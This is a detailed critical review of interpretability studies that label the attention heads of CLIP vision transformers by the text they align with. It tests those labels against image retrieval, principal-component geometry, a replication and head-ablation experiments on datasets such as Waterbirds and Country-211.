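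Other labels also need checking. The main table lists L22.H3 as an object head, and its first five descriptions are of legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table. But one heatmap figure labels it a location head and shows it with descriptions of a museum, villages and the countryside. Either the figure has the wrong head number, perhaps in place of L22.H2, or the longer list of 60 descriptions for L22.H3 also includes places. The researchers also label L21.H15 a location head, although two of its first five descriptions are about scribbles and surrealist art. A later paper, *Pruning the Paradox*, lists the five descriptions of people under L23.H11, but the 2023 appendix lists them under L23.H4.

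A figure in the appendix shows ten descriptions for a head labelled L21.H10, but the first five are exactly those of L21.H0, a colour head. The next five are Laos, a lakeside retreat, African motifs, a blue colour palette and the Galápagos Islands. Only six of the ten descriptions are therefore about colour, although all of the first five are. The later descriptions may account for little of the head's output, but the first five alone make the head look more specialized than the full list does.

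### Images as a check on the labels

A head's list of descriptions could be coherent and still be wrong about what the head does with images, so Gandelsman and colleagues used three visual checks, which they describe as qualitative.

For a head and one of its descriptions t, they scored every image I in a collection by the inner product ⟨T(t), c_head(I)⟩ and displayed the highest-scoring images. The main figure shows the top four images for one description from each of L22.H8 (the letter V), L23.H12 (polka dots), L22.H2 (urban park greenery) and L22.H7 (a winter wonderland), and the images match the descriptions.

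This suggests that the sentence didn't win on a quirk of its text vector, because the top images would then probably have been a jumble. But the top four are fewer than one in ten thousand of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They show one extreme of one axis, not how the head represents ordinary images or what lies at the other end. The check also doesn't compare L23.H12 with other heads. CLIP's complete image vector would presumably find polka dots too, so finding them with this head doesn't establish that it is special. A stronger test would run the same query through all 64 heads and measure how much better the pattern heads do than the rest.

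Research on other networks shows that a neuron's top examples can suggest a misleading label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in one dataset strongly suggested song titles, but the top sentences in another dataset, of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, had nothing to do with them. Many neurons looked consistent within each dataset, so the paper recommends testing on several. *NeuroInspect* (2023) describes a similar problem in the image classifier ResNet-18, where one neuron was associated with long diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces. Someone who saw only a few top images could easily have settled on one of these. The same could happen with a CLIP head, and the published images for the heads come from few sources.

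The appendix partly answers the objection that the examples were hand-picked. The researchers chose three heads at random and retrieved the top three ImageNet images for each of ten descriptions. They report that the text fits the images "in most cases", without giving a number. All three heads are in the clear group of the tally above, whether the first is really L21.H0 or L21.H10. If half of the 64 heads are clear, three random picks will all be clear about 12% of the time, so the draw was somewhat lucky. The test also doesn't show how well the descriptions fit the images for mixed heads.

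The second check uses a single head to find an image's nearest neighbours, without any text. For a query image I, it ranks all other images I′ by ⟨c_head(I), c_head(I′)⟩, the inner product of the head's contributions for the two images. Gandelsman and colleagues call the results "emergent similarity metrics". For one query image, the colour head L23.H8 returns images of black-and-white objects, while the counting head L20.H4 returns images with two objects.

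This seems the most useful of the three checks. The candidate pool plays no part in the ranking, so a biased pool can't produce the match. In the example, different heads also return different images for the same query. The check might also reveal a role that the descriptions miss. L21.H15 appears in the figures as a location head despite its mixed list of descriptions, and perhaps its neighbouring images are more coherent than that list.

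The measure has a technical weakness, though. Unlike TextSpan, it doesn't disregard the head's average contribution, c_avg. If d and d′ are the two images' deviations from that average, then, for a fixed query, the ranking depends on

⟨c_avg, d′⟩ + ⟨d, d′⟩

Only the second term compares the two images. The first is the same for every query, so some images can rank high whatever the query shows. Subtracting the average first would remove this effect. One could also easily turn the check into a measurement by taking images with known colours or known numbers of objects and counting how often the neighbours match the query.

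A head's contribution is a sum over positions, so each patch's term has its own inner product with a description. Plotting these values as a heatmap shows which regions push the head's output towards that description. For L22.H1, the regions with triangles contribute most to the direction labelled "isosceles triangle". For the geolocation head L22.H13, the strongest description of one photograph is "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible show the Eiffel Tower.

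Several explanations fit the Paris example, because a head for landmarks, towers or iron lattices would produce much the same map. To tell them apart, one would need an image of a Paris street without the tower, or of a replica of the tower in another city. The highlighted location is also imperfect evidence of what the head responds to, because earlier attention layers have already moved information between patches by layer 22. Properties of the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, have no particular region against which to check the map.

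The researchers ran one quantitative test of the heatmaps. They added up the contributions of all heads at each position, scored the sums against the name of the image's class, and applied a threshold to separate the object from the background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other methods. This is good evidence that splitting the output by position is meaningful, but it doesn't test whether L22.H13 is about geography, because the method adds all the heads together.

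None of the three checks gives an error rate for the head labels. The examples make it plausible that the clear heads do roughly what their descriptions suggest, at least on the images shown. They can't show that a colour head responds only to colour, and they leave the 15 mixed heads largely unexamined.

### Why some heads have no clear role

Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the unclear heads. A head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack sentences for the property it captures, or several heads may have a coherent role only together.

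The first explanation may fit L22.H9, since its descriptions mention food, soap bubbles and a music performance, which have little in common. But failing to see a connection is weak evidence that there is none. Such a head might also carry several properties, each coherent by itself, which a list of five descriptions would mix together.

A gap in the pool seems more likely for L23.H15. Its list starts with "Resonant harmony" and "Subtle nuance", which hardly describe anything visible, and continues with cheeks, an emotional gaze and a garbled phrase about children. One guess is that the head responds to something about faces that no sentence in the pool describes well, so vague phrases were selected instead. If a larger pool produced a coherent list, that would show the gap was the problem. If the list stayed mixed under several quite different pools, the first explanation would become more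 likely.

The third explanation is the hardest to check with TextSpan because it analyses one head at a time. Suppose that head A contributes *colour + material* and head B contributes *colour − material*, where each word stands for a direction whose strength varies from image to image. Each head alone varies equally along both directions and would look mixed. But the final image vector depends only on their sum, where the material terms cancel and leave twice *colour*. The pair would then have a clear role that can't be seen in either head's list of descriptions.

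It isn't known how common such arrangements are in CLIP. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* assumes that different heads carry distinct mechanisms, and reasons that a feature with both a visual and a lexical (written-word) part must then draw on at least two heads. To keep two heads' signals from blending into one feature, it learns features from each head separately. This would also hide any property that exists only in a combination of heads.

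A direct test would be to run TextSpan on the summed contributions of pairs of heads. The 15 mixed heads form only 105 pairs, so all of them could be tried. Some pairs would look coherent by chance, so a fair test would need random pairs for comparison.

Ma and colleagues add a fourth reading. They treat heads with highly varied descriptions as generalists that hold broad knowledge from pre-training, and they shield these heads from new task-specific information. This may be a sensible precaution when adapting a model, but the descriptions don't establish that the heads are generalists. A head with no coherent role, or one whose property is missing from the pool, could produce the same varied list.

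## How much of a head's output the descriptions capture

Five coherent descriptions could account for only a small part of what a head does. TextSpan ranks sentences by the variance they explain, but the printed lists don't include the amounts. Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions by discarding everything else and measuring how well CLIP still classified images.

### The projection test

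Gandelsman et al. ran TextSpan on each of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14, with list lengths m of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. For each m, they simultaneously replaced every head's contribution with its projection onto the span of that head's m descriptions, and mean-ablated the MLP blocks and the earlier attention layers. Each image's representation then consisted of an average plus the part of the late heads' output that the descriptions could express.

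With 60 descriptions per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. The projection caused only part of this 2.48-point drop. Mean-ablating the MLP blocks alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points, so the projection and the removal of the early attention layers together probably account for about 1.35 points.

This result shows that the descriptions together preserve nearly everything ImageNet classification needs from the late heads. It doesn't give a figure for any single head, because the test changes all of them at once. Accuracy might be much the same if the descriptions fitted 50 heads well and 14 badly. Accuracy also doesn't measure explained variance. A classifier only has to rank the right class above 999 others, so a projection could discard a lot of variation unrelated to object classes without losing accuracy.

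A score for each property would give more information about how specialized a head is. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues used such a score to find consistent patterns of specialization in models that generate text.

### Why sixty descriptions are almost bound to be enough

Approximating each head's output in a 60-dimensional subspace reduces it from about 64 dimensions to 60. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the output as 768-dimensional, but a head's inner width limits its contributions to about 64 of those dimensions, plus one or two that the final layer normalization can add.

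TextSpan picks directions that lie in the head's output space and are perpendicular to each other, so 60 of them cover 60 of the roughly 64 available dimensions, whatever the sentences mean. The remaining dimensions tend to have the least variance because the algorithm picks high-variance directions first. A pool of recipes or legal phrases would probably capture almost as much of the output at m = 60, if its vectors were varied enough.

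The 72.77% figure confirms the ablations' finding that the last four attention layers carry most of the information, but it is weak evidence about whether the descriptions are good labels.

Short lists are more informative because at m = 10 the descriptions leave more than 50 dimensions uncovered, so accuracy depends on whether the sentences point along the directions that matter. The inner width in ViT-H/14 is 80, so a fair comparison between models would also have to choose m relative to the width.

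### What the other pools add

Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the test with the pools of common words and random vectors, which also have 3,498 entries each. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either at every list length.

How much this means depends on how the random vectors were treated. They were drawn from a Gaussian distribution in all 768 dimensions, while the pseudocode takes candidates that are already projected onto the head's output space. If the random vectors were projected too, the comparison was fair. Ten random directions within a 64-dimensional space cover 16% of the variance on average, and sixty cover 94%. TextSpan would do better because it picks the best of 3,498 candidates, but even the best candidate would match any given axis poorly. It would typically have a cosine of about 0.4 with the head's main axis and capture about 17% of the variance along it.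 Sentences that fit the head better should therefore have a clear advantage in short lists and almost none by m = 60.

Without the projection, sixty random directions would cover only about 8% of the variance before any selection, since 60 is about 8% of 768. The random pool would then have done much worse at every length for a reason unrelated to meaning. The paper's description of the baseline doesn't mention the projection, but the pseudocode makes it likely that the random vectors were projected.

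Random vectors are a weak control. CLIP learned its shared space from captions, so vectors of real text probably align with directions along which images differ, whatever the text is about. The common words are a better control because they are real text too. The sentences outperform them, which suggests that phrases describing photographs fit the heads better than isolated words do, many of which ("the", "of") describe nothing visible.

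The pool of 28,767 class-specific sentences had an advantage only in short lists, as one would expect if the 64-dimension limit explains the results for long lists. This advantage is hard to interpret because the larger pool has eight times as many candidates, and ChatGPT wrote them for the same ImageNet classes that the test uses.

None of these comparisons tests whether a head needs its own descriptions. Swapping the lists would test this, for example by projecting the output of the colour head L22.H11 onto the first ten descriptions of the letters head L22.H8. If accuracy fell much further than with the colour head's own ten, the match between a head and its descriptions would matter. If accuracy were about the same with either list, the descriptions would be serving as a generic set of directions.

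### Principal components of the late heads

In a study published in 2025, researchers used 80,000 ImageNet images to measure the principal components of every head in several large vision transformers. The table gives averages over the 16 heads in a layer for the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14, the model whose heads Gandelsman and colleagues labelled.

| Layer | Components needed for 99% of variance | Dimension estimated from nearest neighbours | Variance explained by first component |
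|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 50% |
| 8 | 57.6 | 28.1 | 15% |
| 14 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 61.9 | 25.7 | 9% |
| 21 | 61.9 | 23.2 | 10% |
| 22 | 61.0 | 20.6 | 11% |
| 23 | 60.2 | 19.1 | 9% |

The late heads use almost all of their 64 dimensions. Their first component explains only about 10% of the variance, roughly six times the 1.6% it would explain if the variance were spread evenly across all 64.

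This limits how much the lists of five can capture, because no five sentences can explain more variance than the first five components. Each of these components explains at most as much as the first, so five descriptions can cover no more than about half of the variance in an average late head. The actual share must be lower, since later components are smaller and sentences don't line up exactly with them. The count of 32 clear heads in the previous section therefore concerns the largest directions in each head's output, and at least half of the variation lies outside them. Some of that variation may concern the same property, but the figure with ten descriptions for one colour head suggests that not all of it does, since four of the last five were about something else.

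### Flat directions and curved surfaces

The third column of the table comes from a method called TwoNN, which estimates how many numbers one needs to locate a point within a cloud of data, even if the cloud is bent. For each point it compares the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour with the distance r₂ to the second nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a surface of dimension d, then

average of ln(r₂ / r₁) = 1/d

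On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is often more than twice as far away as its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is only about 5% farther, because neighbours can lie in so many directions.

Principal component analysis and TwoNN can give very different estimates of the dimension of curved data. One number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on a circle, but principal component analysis finds two dimensions. In layer 23, it gives about 60 dimensions for a head's output, while TwoNN gives about 19. The researchers conclude that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces and that the curvature grows with depth.

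The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low for high-dimensional data. A flat cloud of points that is much wider in some directions than in others can also lower them. The trend across layers is more convincing. Between layers 14 and 23, the TwoNN estimate falls from 30.5 to 19.1, while the number of principal components hardly changes.

TextSpan can only add up straight directions, so it may need several descriptions for one property that varies along a curve. If a head arranged hues in a circle, hue would occupy at least two directions, and TextSpan would list at least two descriptions for it. A curve through more dimensions would need more descriptions. A long run of colour descriptions could therefore reflect one property that varies along a curve rather than separate features for red, blue and orange. The description of any one direction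 may also be accurate for only part of the curve.

The geometry alone isn't evidence that heads have nameable roles, because DINOv2, a vision transformer trained only on images, shows the same pattern more strongly. Its last layer has 62.6 principal components and a TwoNN estimate of 14.6.

### Does the largest component match the label?

The same researchers also tested whether TextSpan's descriptions mainly reflect a head's first principal component. They ran TextSpan on the full output of each of the 64 late heads and ran Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, the version of matching pursuit for a single vector, on the first component alone. Each method selected five sentences from the 2023 pool.

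The score for how closely the two lists match is the cosine similarity between them, measured in standard deviations from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool. L22.H8, the letters head, scored highest, at 4.93. TextSpan chose F, V, D, T and X for it, and the first component gave F, P, T, X and B. At the other extreme, L20.H8 scored 0.02. Its whole output gave the Galápagos Islands, Norway, "Evocative beauty", "Vibrant urban energy" and a skirt, while its first component gave "Unspoiled beauty", Portugal, autumn leaves, a candid gaze and Cyprus.

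The scores can be set against the earlier tally, which sorted the same heads by how many of their five descriptions share a property:

| Group in the tally | Heads | Median agreement | Heads scoring 2 or more | Heads scoring below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 32 | 1.90 | 13 | 9 |
| Leaning | 17 | 0.74 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 15 | 0.63 | 1 | 10 |

In heads with coherent lists, the largest component tends to have a similar description. The two measures aren't independent, since both use TextSpan and the same pool, but the method doesn't guarantee this much agreement. The agreement is some evidence that the clear labels describe a real feature of the heads.

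L21.H5 is the only mixed head that scores above 2. Its score of 2.94 may be an artefact, because scores are absolute values and two lists that are much less alike than average would also score high.

The letters head's score of 4.93 is also weaker evidence of specialization than it appears, because the sentences about letters are nearly identical. Any two lists of them would probably score high, even with no letter in common. A head for places could be just as specialized and score lower, because its sentences vary more in wording.

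The researchers infer that in some heads the first component captures nearly all the essential information about the specialized role, while in others the role is distributed over several components. The claim about the first component seems too strong if it refers to the share of the head's output. In the average late head, that component accounts for only about a tenth of the variance, and the agreement score measures how similar the texts are, not how much variance they cover. A safer reading is that in a sharp head such as L22.H8, the largest component and the next few all concern the same property, though the head's output is still spread over many directions.

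Low-scoring heads seem to be of more than one kind. L20.H8 is probably diffuse, because its descriptions are about scenery and mood under every method but the lists have no sentence in common. The colour heads L22.H10 and L22.H11 score only 0.59 and 0.58, although their 2023 lists are almost entirely about colour. The other three colour heads score between 2.87 and 3.73. Colour in these two low-scoring heads may be divided among several components of similar size, or each head's largest component may concern something else that no single sentence describes well.

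### Running TextSpan again

The 2025 experiment is also a small replication of the 2023 work, because it used the same model and pool. For L22.H8, TextSpan returned the same five letters in a slightly different order. For the location head L21.H11, it returned three of the original five (Cyprus, Rio de Janeiro and the Arizona desert), and the two new ones, Ontario and the Scottish highlands, are also places.

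L20.H8 did worse, with only "Vibrant urban energy" appearing in both lists. The head was in the clear group because at least four descriptions in the 2023 list concerned places (Rioja, Borneo, Icelandic glaciers and an oceanside scene). At most three in the new list do, so it would no longer qualify.

The differences presumably come from the images or from implementation details. Three heads are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern is plausible. When one property dominates the largest directions, a different sample of images will change which sentence is chosen but not its subject. When many directions have similar variance and no common subject, small changes can produce a different list. Repeating the procedure on several random samples of images would take little compute and would show how many of the 32 clear labels are stable.

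Replacing TextSpan with a closely similar algorithm, Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, made little difference to the descriptions of three other heads. The descriptions of the season head, L22.H7, still included all four seasons, and those of the counting head, L23.H10, still included both groups of subjects and written numbers. L22.H11 kept four of its five original descriptions, with an amber colour in place of red.

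### The same heads on other images

These results rest largely on ImageNet photographs. To see whether heads vary in the same way on other images, the researchers computed each head's principal components on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, then compared the components from each with those from ImageNet. The other datasets included scenes, textures, cars, sketches, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits and 10,000 images of random pixel values.

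Their measure pairs up the components from two datasets. It takes the pair with the highest cosine, sets both components aside and repeats. It then multiplies each pair's cosine by the weights of its two components, which reflect how much the head varies along them. If s_n is the product for the nth pair, and w_n and w′_n are the nth weights for the two datasets, the similarity is

√( Σ s_n² / Σ (w_n · w′_n)² )

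A value of 1 means that the head varies along the same directions in the same proportions. Suppose a head has a colour axis with weight 3 and a shape axis with weight 1 on ImageNet, and the weights are reversed on a second dataset. Each axis pairs with itself and gives a product of 3, so the similarity is √(18/82), or about 0.47, although the axes are identical. A low score can therefore mean that a different aspect of the images varies, even if the head's directions still stand for the same things.

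Heads in the first layers had high similarity scores on almost every dataset. Scores generally fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads stood out for each dataset. Three of these heads have familiar labels.

The season head L22.H7 behaved similarly on ImageNet and on several datasets with outdoor views: SUN397 (scenes), GTSRB (traffic signs) and, most clearly, EuroSAT (satellite images). This fits the label, but a head that responds to greenery or snow would give the same result, since satellite images of fields and forests differ mainly in vegetation and ground cover. Such a head might get season descriptions on ImageNet because those are the closest sentences in the pool.

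The grey-shade head L22.H11 behaved very differently on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of greyscale drawings of the ImageNet classes. This also fits its description, because the images don't differ in whether they are colour or greyscale, so the head's output has to vary with something else.

Head L23.H10, which Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "counting", stood out on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). Every MNIST image shows a single digit, so a head that only counted objects could not tell the images apart. The result suggests that the head also responds to written numerals. Its descriptions support this, since they include "The number fifteen" as well as "Image with six subjects".

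L23.H1 also stood out on both digit datasets, but it stood out on the control images of random pixels too, so the researchers consider it less specific than L23.H10. L23.H1 is one of the mixed heads in the tally, with descriptions that range from a retro diner to an antique artefact.

These cases support the labels, but less strongly than they might seem to. The evidence is high similarity for the season and number heads but low similarity for the grey-shade head. Each interpretation is sensible, but the researchers chose heads that stood out and then read their descriptions. With 64 late heads and 13 comparisons, some apparent matches are likely to arise by chance. It would be more convincing to predict from the labels which heads should change on which dataset, and then check all of them.

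The measure also doesn't account for the overall strength of a head's response. If a head's output varied a hundred times less on MNIST than on ImageNet, but in the same proportions, its score would still be 1. The researchers call L23.H10 "highly activated" on the digit datasets, but the similarity score can only show that its output varies along directions similar to those on ImageNet, not how strongly it varies.

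## What happens when labelled heads are removed

A head's descriptions and top images show what its output varies with, but CLIP might make little use of that output. Removing the head tests whether the model depends on it. If the label "colour" is right, removing the colour heads should lower accuracy on tasks that need colour and have little effect on other tasks. It should also lower accuracy on the colour tasks more than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Without that comparison, a fall in accuracy could just mean that late heads matter, which the ablations of whole layers had already shown.

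### Waterbirds without the place heads

When a property misleads the model, removing the heads that specialize in it should help. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a 2019 dataset that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Both kinds appear against water and land, which makes four groups. The intact ViT-L/14 recognized 94.8% of the landbirds on land but only 47.7% of those on water, so it was clearly using the background. The usual measure for this dataset is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

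The researchers read the TextSpan lists, marked the heads that seemed to respond to named locations or kinds of setting, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of all these heads without further training. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Model | Place heads removed | Best of five random removals | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
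| ViT-L/14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

Overall accuracy also rose, by 11.1 points in ViT-L/14 and 7.1 points in each of the other two models.

The results for the separate groups, in per cent before and after removal, suggest that the place heads do not matter far more in ViT-L/14 than in the smaller and larger models, although worst-group accuracy gives that impression.

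| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

For each kind of bird, the gap in accuracy between its usual background and the misleading one indicates how strongly the background affects the model. Removing the place heads roughly halved this gap, averaged over the two kinds, from about 37 points to 18 in both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and from 29 to 15 in ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14 still has low accuracy on its worst group because it classifies too many birds as landbirds, even on water, and the place heads aren't responsible for that.

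Removing the heads raised accuracy in every model for both landbirds and waterbirds on misleading backgrounds. This rules out the explanation that the removal only made the models more likely to answer "landbird", since waterbirds would then have lost accuracy. Waterbirds on water did lose accuracy in every model, which also fits the heads' label, because the background had been helping there.

However, about half of the background's influence remained. Since the early attention layers and the MLP blocks contribute little directly, much of this remaining influence probably reaches the output through late heads that had not been labelled as place heads. Labelling seems to identify some, but not all, of the heads that carry a lot of information about place.

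### Why random removal also helped

In ViT-L/14, the best result from removing random heads was a ten-point rise in worst-group accuracy, two-fifths of the gain from removing the place heads. This seems to be a problem for the labels, because random heads shouldn't have much to do with backgrounds.

Part of the explanation is that a random draw is likely to include some place heads. In the earlier tally of this model, ten of the 64 late heads were clear place heads and nine more leaned towards place. If the ten random heads also came from those 64, a draw would contain three or more clear place heads 18% of the time, and at least one of five draws would do so 63% of the time. Reporting the best of five draws favours whichever one happened to contain the most useful heads.

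Random removal could also have made the model answer "landbird" more often, which would raise ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group without reducing the influence of the background. The paper doesn't report results for each group in the random draws, so it doesn't rule this out.

Using the best of five random removals is a stricter test of the labels than using their average. Removing the place heads still had a larger effect, by 15.2 points in ViT-L/14, 5.2 in ViT-B/16 and 6.3 in ViT-H/14. But the paper doesn't report how many place heads were removed. If the number was closer to 19 than to ten, removing ten random heads was too few for a fair comparison.

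### The 2026 rerun

Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment on ViT-L/14 with zero-ablation and also tried removing only parts of heads. Their method splits each head's weight matrix into 64 directions, called singular vectors, and describes each one with five concepts. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly the concepts for each of the 4,096 directions related to background or location. They then removed every direction that scored 3 or more.

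| Version of ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole place heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Place directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

A second team removed whole heads and got a gain only a little smaller than the original one, which reached 72.9%. The gain may be smaller because zero-ablation also removes each head's average contribution, or because the team used a slightly different list of place heads.

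The random control is better than the one from 2023 because it removes as many directions as the targeted edit does and its result is an average. Removing random directions lowered accuracy slightly, so removing part of the late heads doesn't help by itself. But the random directions come from many heads at once, so this control doesn't measure the average effect of removing whole heads at random.

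Removing only the matching directions did 2.6 points better than removing whole heads, perhaps because the place heads also carry some information about the birds. But the difference is small, and the two methods also select what to remove differently, since a place direction can lie in a head with another label. Editing the weights also changes what later layers receive, whereas the 2023 experiment changed only the direct effects.

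### Country recognition without location heads

*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) reports the effect of removing heads for a property that the task needs, unlike in Waterbirds, where the property is a nuisance. The task, Country-211, is to name the country where a photograph was taken. Removing the location heads of a ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels, such as animals, had little effect.

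This is probably the closest match in the literature to the test described at the start of this section, and the effect may come from very few heads. The starting accuracy is that of OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The experiment used only heads whose five descriptions all fit their label. In this model, just one such head, L11.H6, is labelled "Locations", and two others are labelled "Settings". If the researchers removed only L11.H6, accuracy fell by 8.7 points, or 38%, from the loss of one head. Removing all ten heads with five matching descriptions lowered it by 12.1 points, which is not much more.

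The reverse test, on the object photographs of CIFAR-10, is less convincing. In a ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.02% without the object heads, to 87.02% without the location heads and to 87.22% without the colour heads. Removing the object heads lowered accuracy most, as expected from their label, but only by about one percentage point more than removing the others. That difference may also reflect the number of heads removed. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has three object heads, two location heads and one colour head that meet the same standard. If the test used that model, the losses per head are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points, which are nearly the same. The starting accuracy of 87.6% also differs from the 75.68% reported for this model on CIFAR-10 in the paper's main results.

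### Coherent heads against incoherent ones

The same paper ran a broader comparison using its Concept Consistency Score (CCS), which counts how many of a head's five descriptions fit its label. In six models and on seven image-classification datasets, it removed either all the heads with a score of 5 or all those with a score of 0 or 1. It did this by zero-ablation, setting these heads' attention weights to zero as the network runs. This also affects every later layer, so a loss of accuracy needn't come from the heads' direct contributions, which are what the descriptions are about.

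Removing the high-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing the low-scoring heads in 37 of the 42 comparisons. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, for example, removing the high-scoring heads cut accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, from 49.85% to 25.49%, while removing the low-scoring heads cut it only to 47.27%. The high-scoring heads also mattered more for finding videos from text descriptions.

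But the groups differ in size. ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B has 21 high-scoring heads and only three low-scoring ones, so removing the high-scoring group would probably cause a larger loss even if the score meant nothing. The table below averages the losses over the seven datasets, in percentage points, and divides them by the number of heads removed. The per-head figures are rough, because the effects of removing several heads don't simply add up.

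| Model and training data | High-scoring heads | Average loss | Loss per head | Low-scoring heads | Average loss | Loss per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 | 8.4 | 1.05 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 | 15.0 | 1.50 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 13 | 13.1 | 1.01 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.33 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 11 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
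| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 21 | 4.9 | 0.23 | 3 | about 0 | about 0 |

After this adjustment, the high-scoring heads still matter clearly more in four of the six models. In the DataComp model the two groups are about equal, and in the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16 the low-scoring heads matter more. The most striking exception is that version's result on CIFAR-10, where removing its six low-scoring heads lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and removing its 13 high-scoring heads lowered it by 3.9. Three of those six low-scoring heads are in layer 8, the earliest of the four layers studied, and none is in the last layer. They may matter mainly through their effect on later layers, which TextSpan leaves out.

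The position of the heads could also mislead in the other direction. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the final layer, compared with one of the four low-scoring heads. Heads in that layer have strong direct effects whatever their labels, so a fair control would match both the number of heads removed and their layers.

As a control, the paper also removed an equal number of heads chosen at random from those outside the high-scoring group, and averaged the results over five draws. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), this did much less damage than removing the high-scoring heads in the smaller models, but the difference was smaller in the larger ones. The control answers the objection about group size, but not the one about layers.

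On Oxford-Pets, a dataset for classifying cat and dog breeds, removing heads improved the accuracy of both ViT-L/14 models. The LAION-2B version rose from 54.1% to 56.1% without its 21 high-scoring heads and to 57.2% without its three low-scoring ones. But the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16 lost 17.3 points without its high-scoring heads and 16.0 without its low-scoring ones. The effect varies so much between models that results from any single dataset here seem to warrant caution.

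Even a perfectly controlled version of this comparison would mainly show that heads with coherent descriptions are important. A head could be vital for recognizing food and still carry five unrelated properties. Comparing losses across tasks gives better evidence of specialization. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, nine of the 16 high-scoring heads have the label "Locations". With all 16 removed, the model lost 27% of its accuracy on Country-211 and no more than about 3% on any of the other six datasets. Country-211 is fragile in general, since removing the low-scoring heads also hurt it most, but that loss was only 4%, so most of the difference probably comes from the high-scoring heads' role.

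Removing the high-scoring heads also reduced race or gender skew in how the models matched faces to occupations, in 11 of 12 comparisons on the FairFace dataset. The skew fell most in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, from 64.61 to 55.55 for race. The paper gives no results for removing random heads on this task, so the change might reflect general damage to the model rather than the loss of what these heads encode.

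### When removing heads improves the model

The Oxford-Pets result isn't unusual. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, the source of the earlier measurements of principal components, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) zeroed the contributions to the output from all the MLP blocks and 95% of the attention heads. This left about 19 of the 384 heads in a large model and seven of the 144 in a base model. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets.

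One way of choosing the heads was to measure how well each one, by itself, classified labelled images from the task. The table gives average accuracy over the ten datasets.

| Model | 5% of heads, random | 5% of heads, chosen by accuracy | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, OpenCLIP | 33% | 73% | 70% |
| Large, OpenAI | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Base, OpenCLIP | 25% | 65% | 67% |
| Base, OpenAI | 21% | 56% | 60% |

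A few well-chosen heads did about as well as the whole model, and far better than random ones. In the large OpenCLIP model, they did slightly better than the whole model, but only because accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, rose from 54% to 85%. Without MNIST, the chosen heads and the whole model both average 71%.

Choosing heads with labelled images favours this result but isn't essential to it. Basile and colleagues also selected heads by how closely their output correlated with the model's final output, which requires no labels and no knowledge of the task. In the large OpenCLIP model, this gave 71%. Keeping all 384 heads and zeroing only the MLP blocks gave 62%. The MLP blocks hardly mattered in the earlier experiment, which replaced them with their averages instead of zeros. They probably add a large constant part to the output, and removing it disturbs the comparison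 with text even though it is the same for every image.

This experiment never used the heads' text labels. The researchers kept only the heads that did best on MNIST, then described the remaining output with sentences from the 2023 pool. The top three sentences were about images of three, six and two subjects. For the whole model, only one of the top three mentioned a number, and another was about a whirlpool of brimstone. The heads were chosen for reading digits before anyone looked at the descriptions, yet the descriptions were about counting. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the counting head L23.H10 responds to written numerals.

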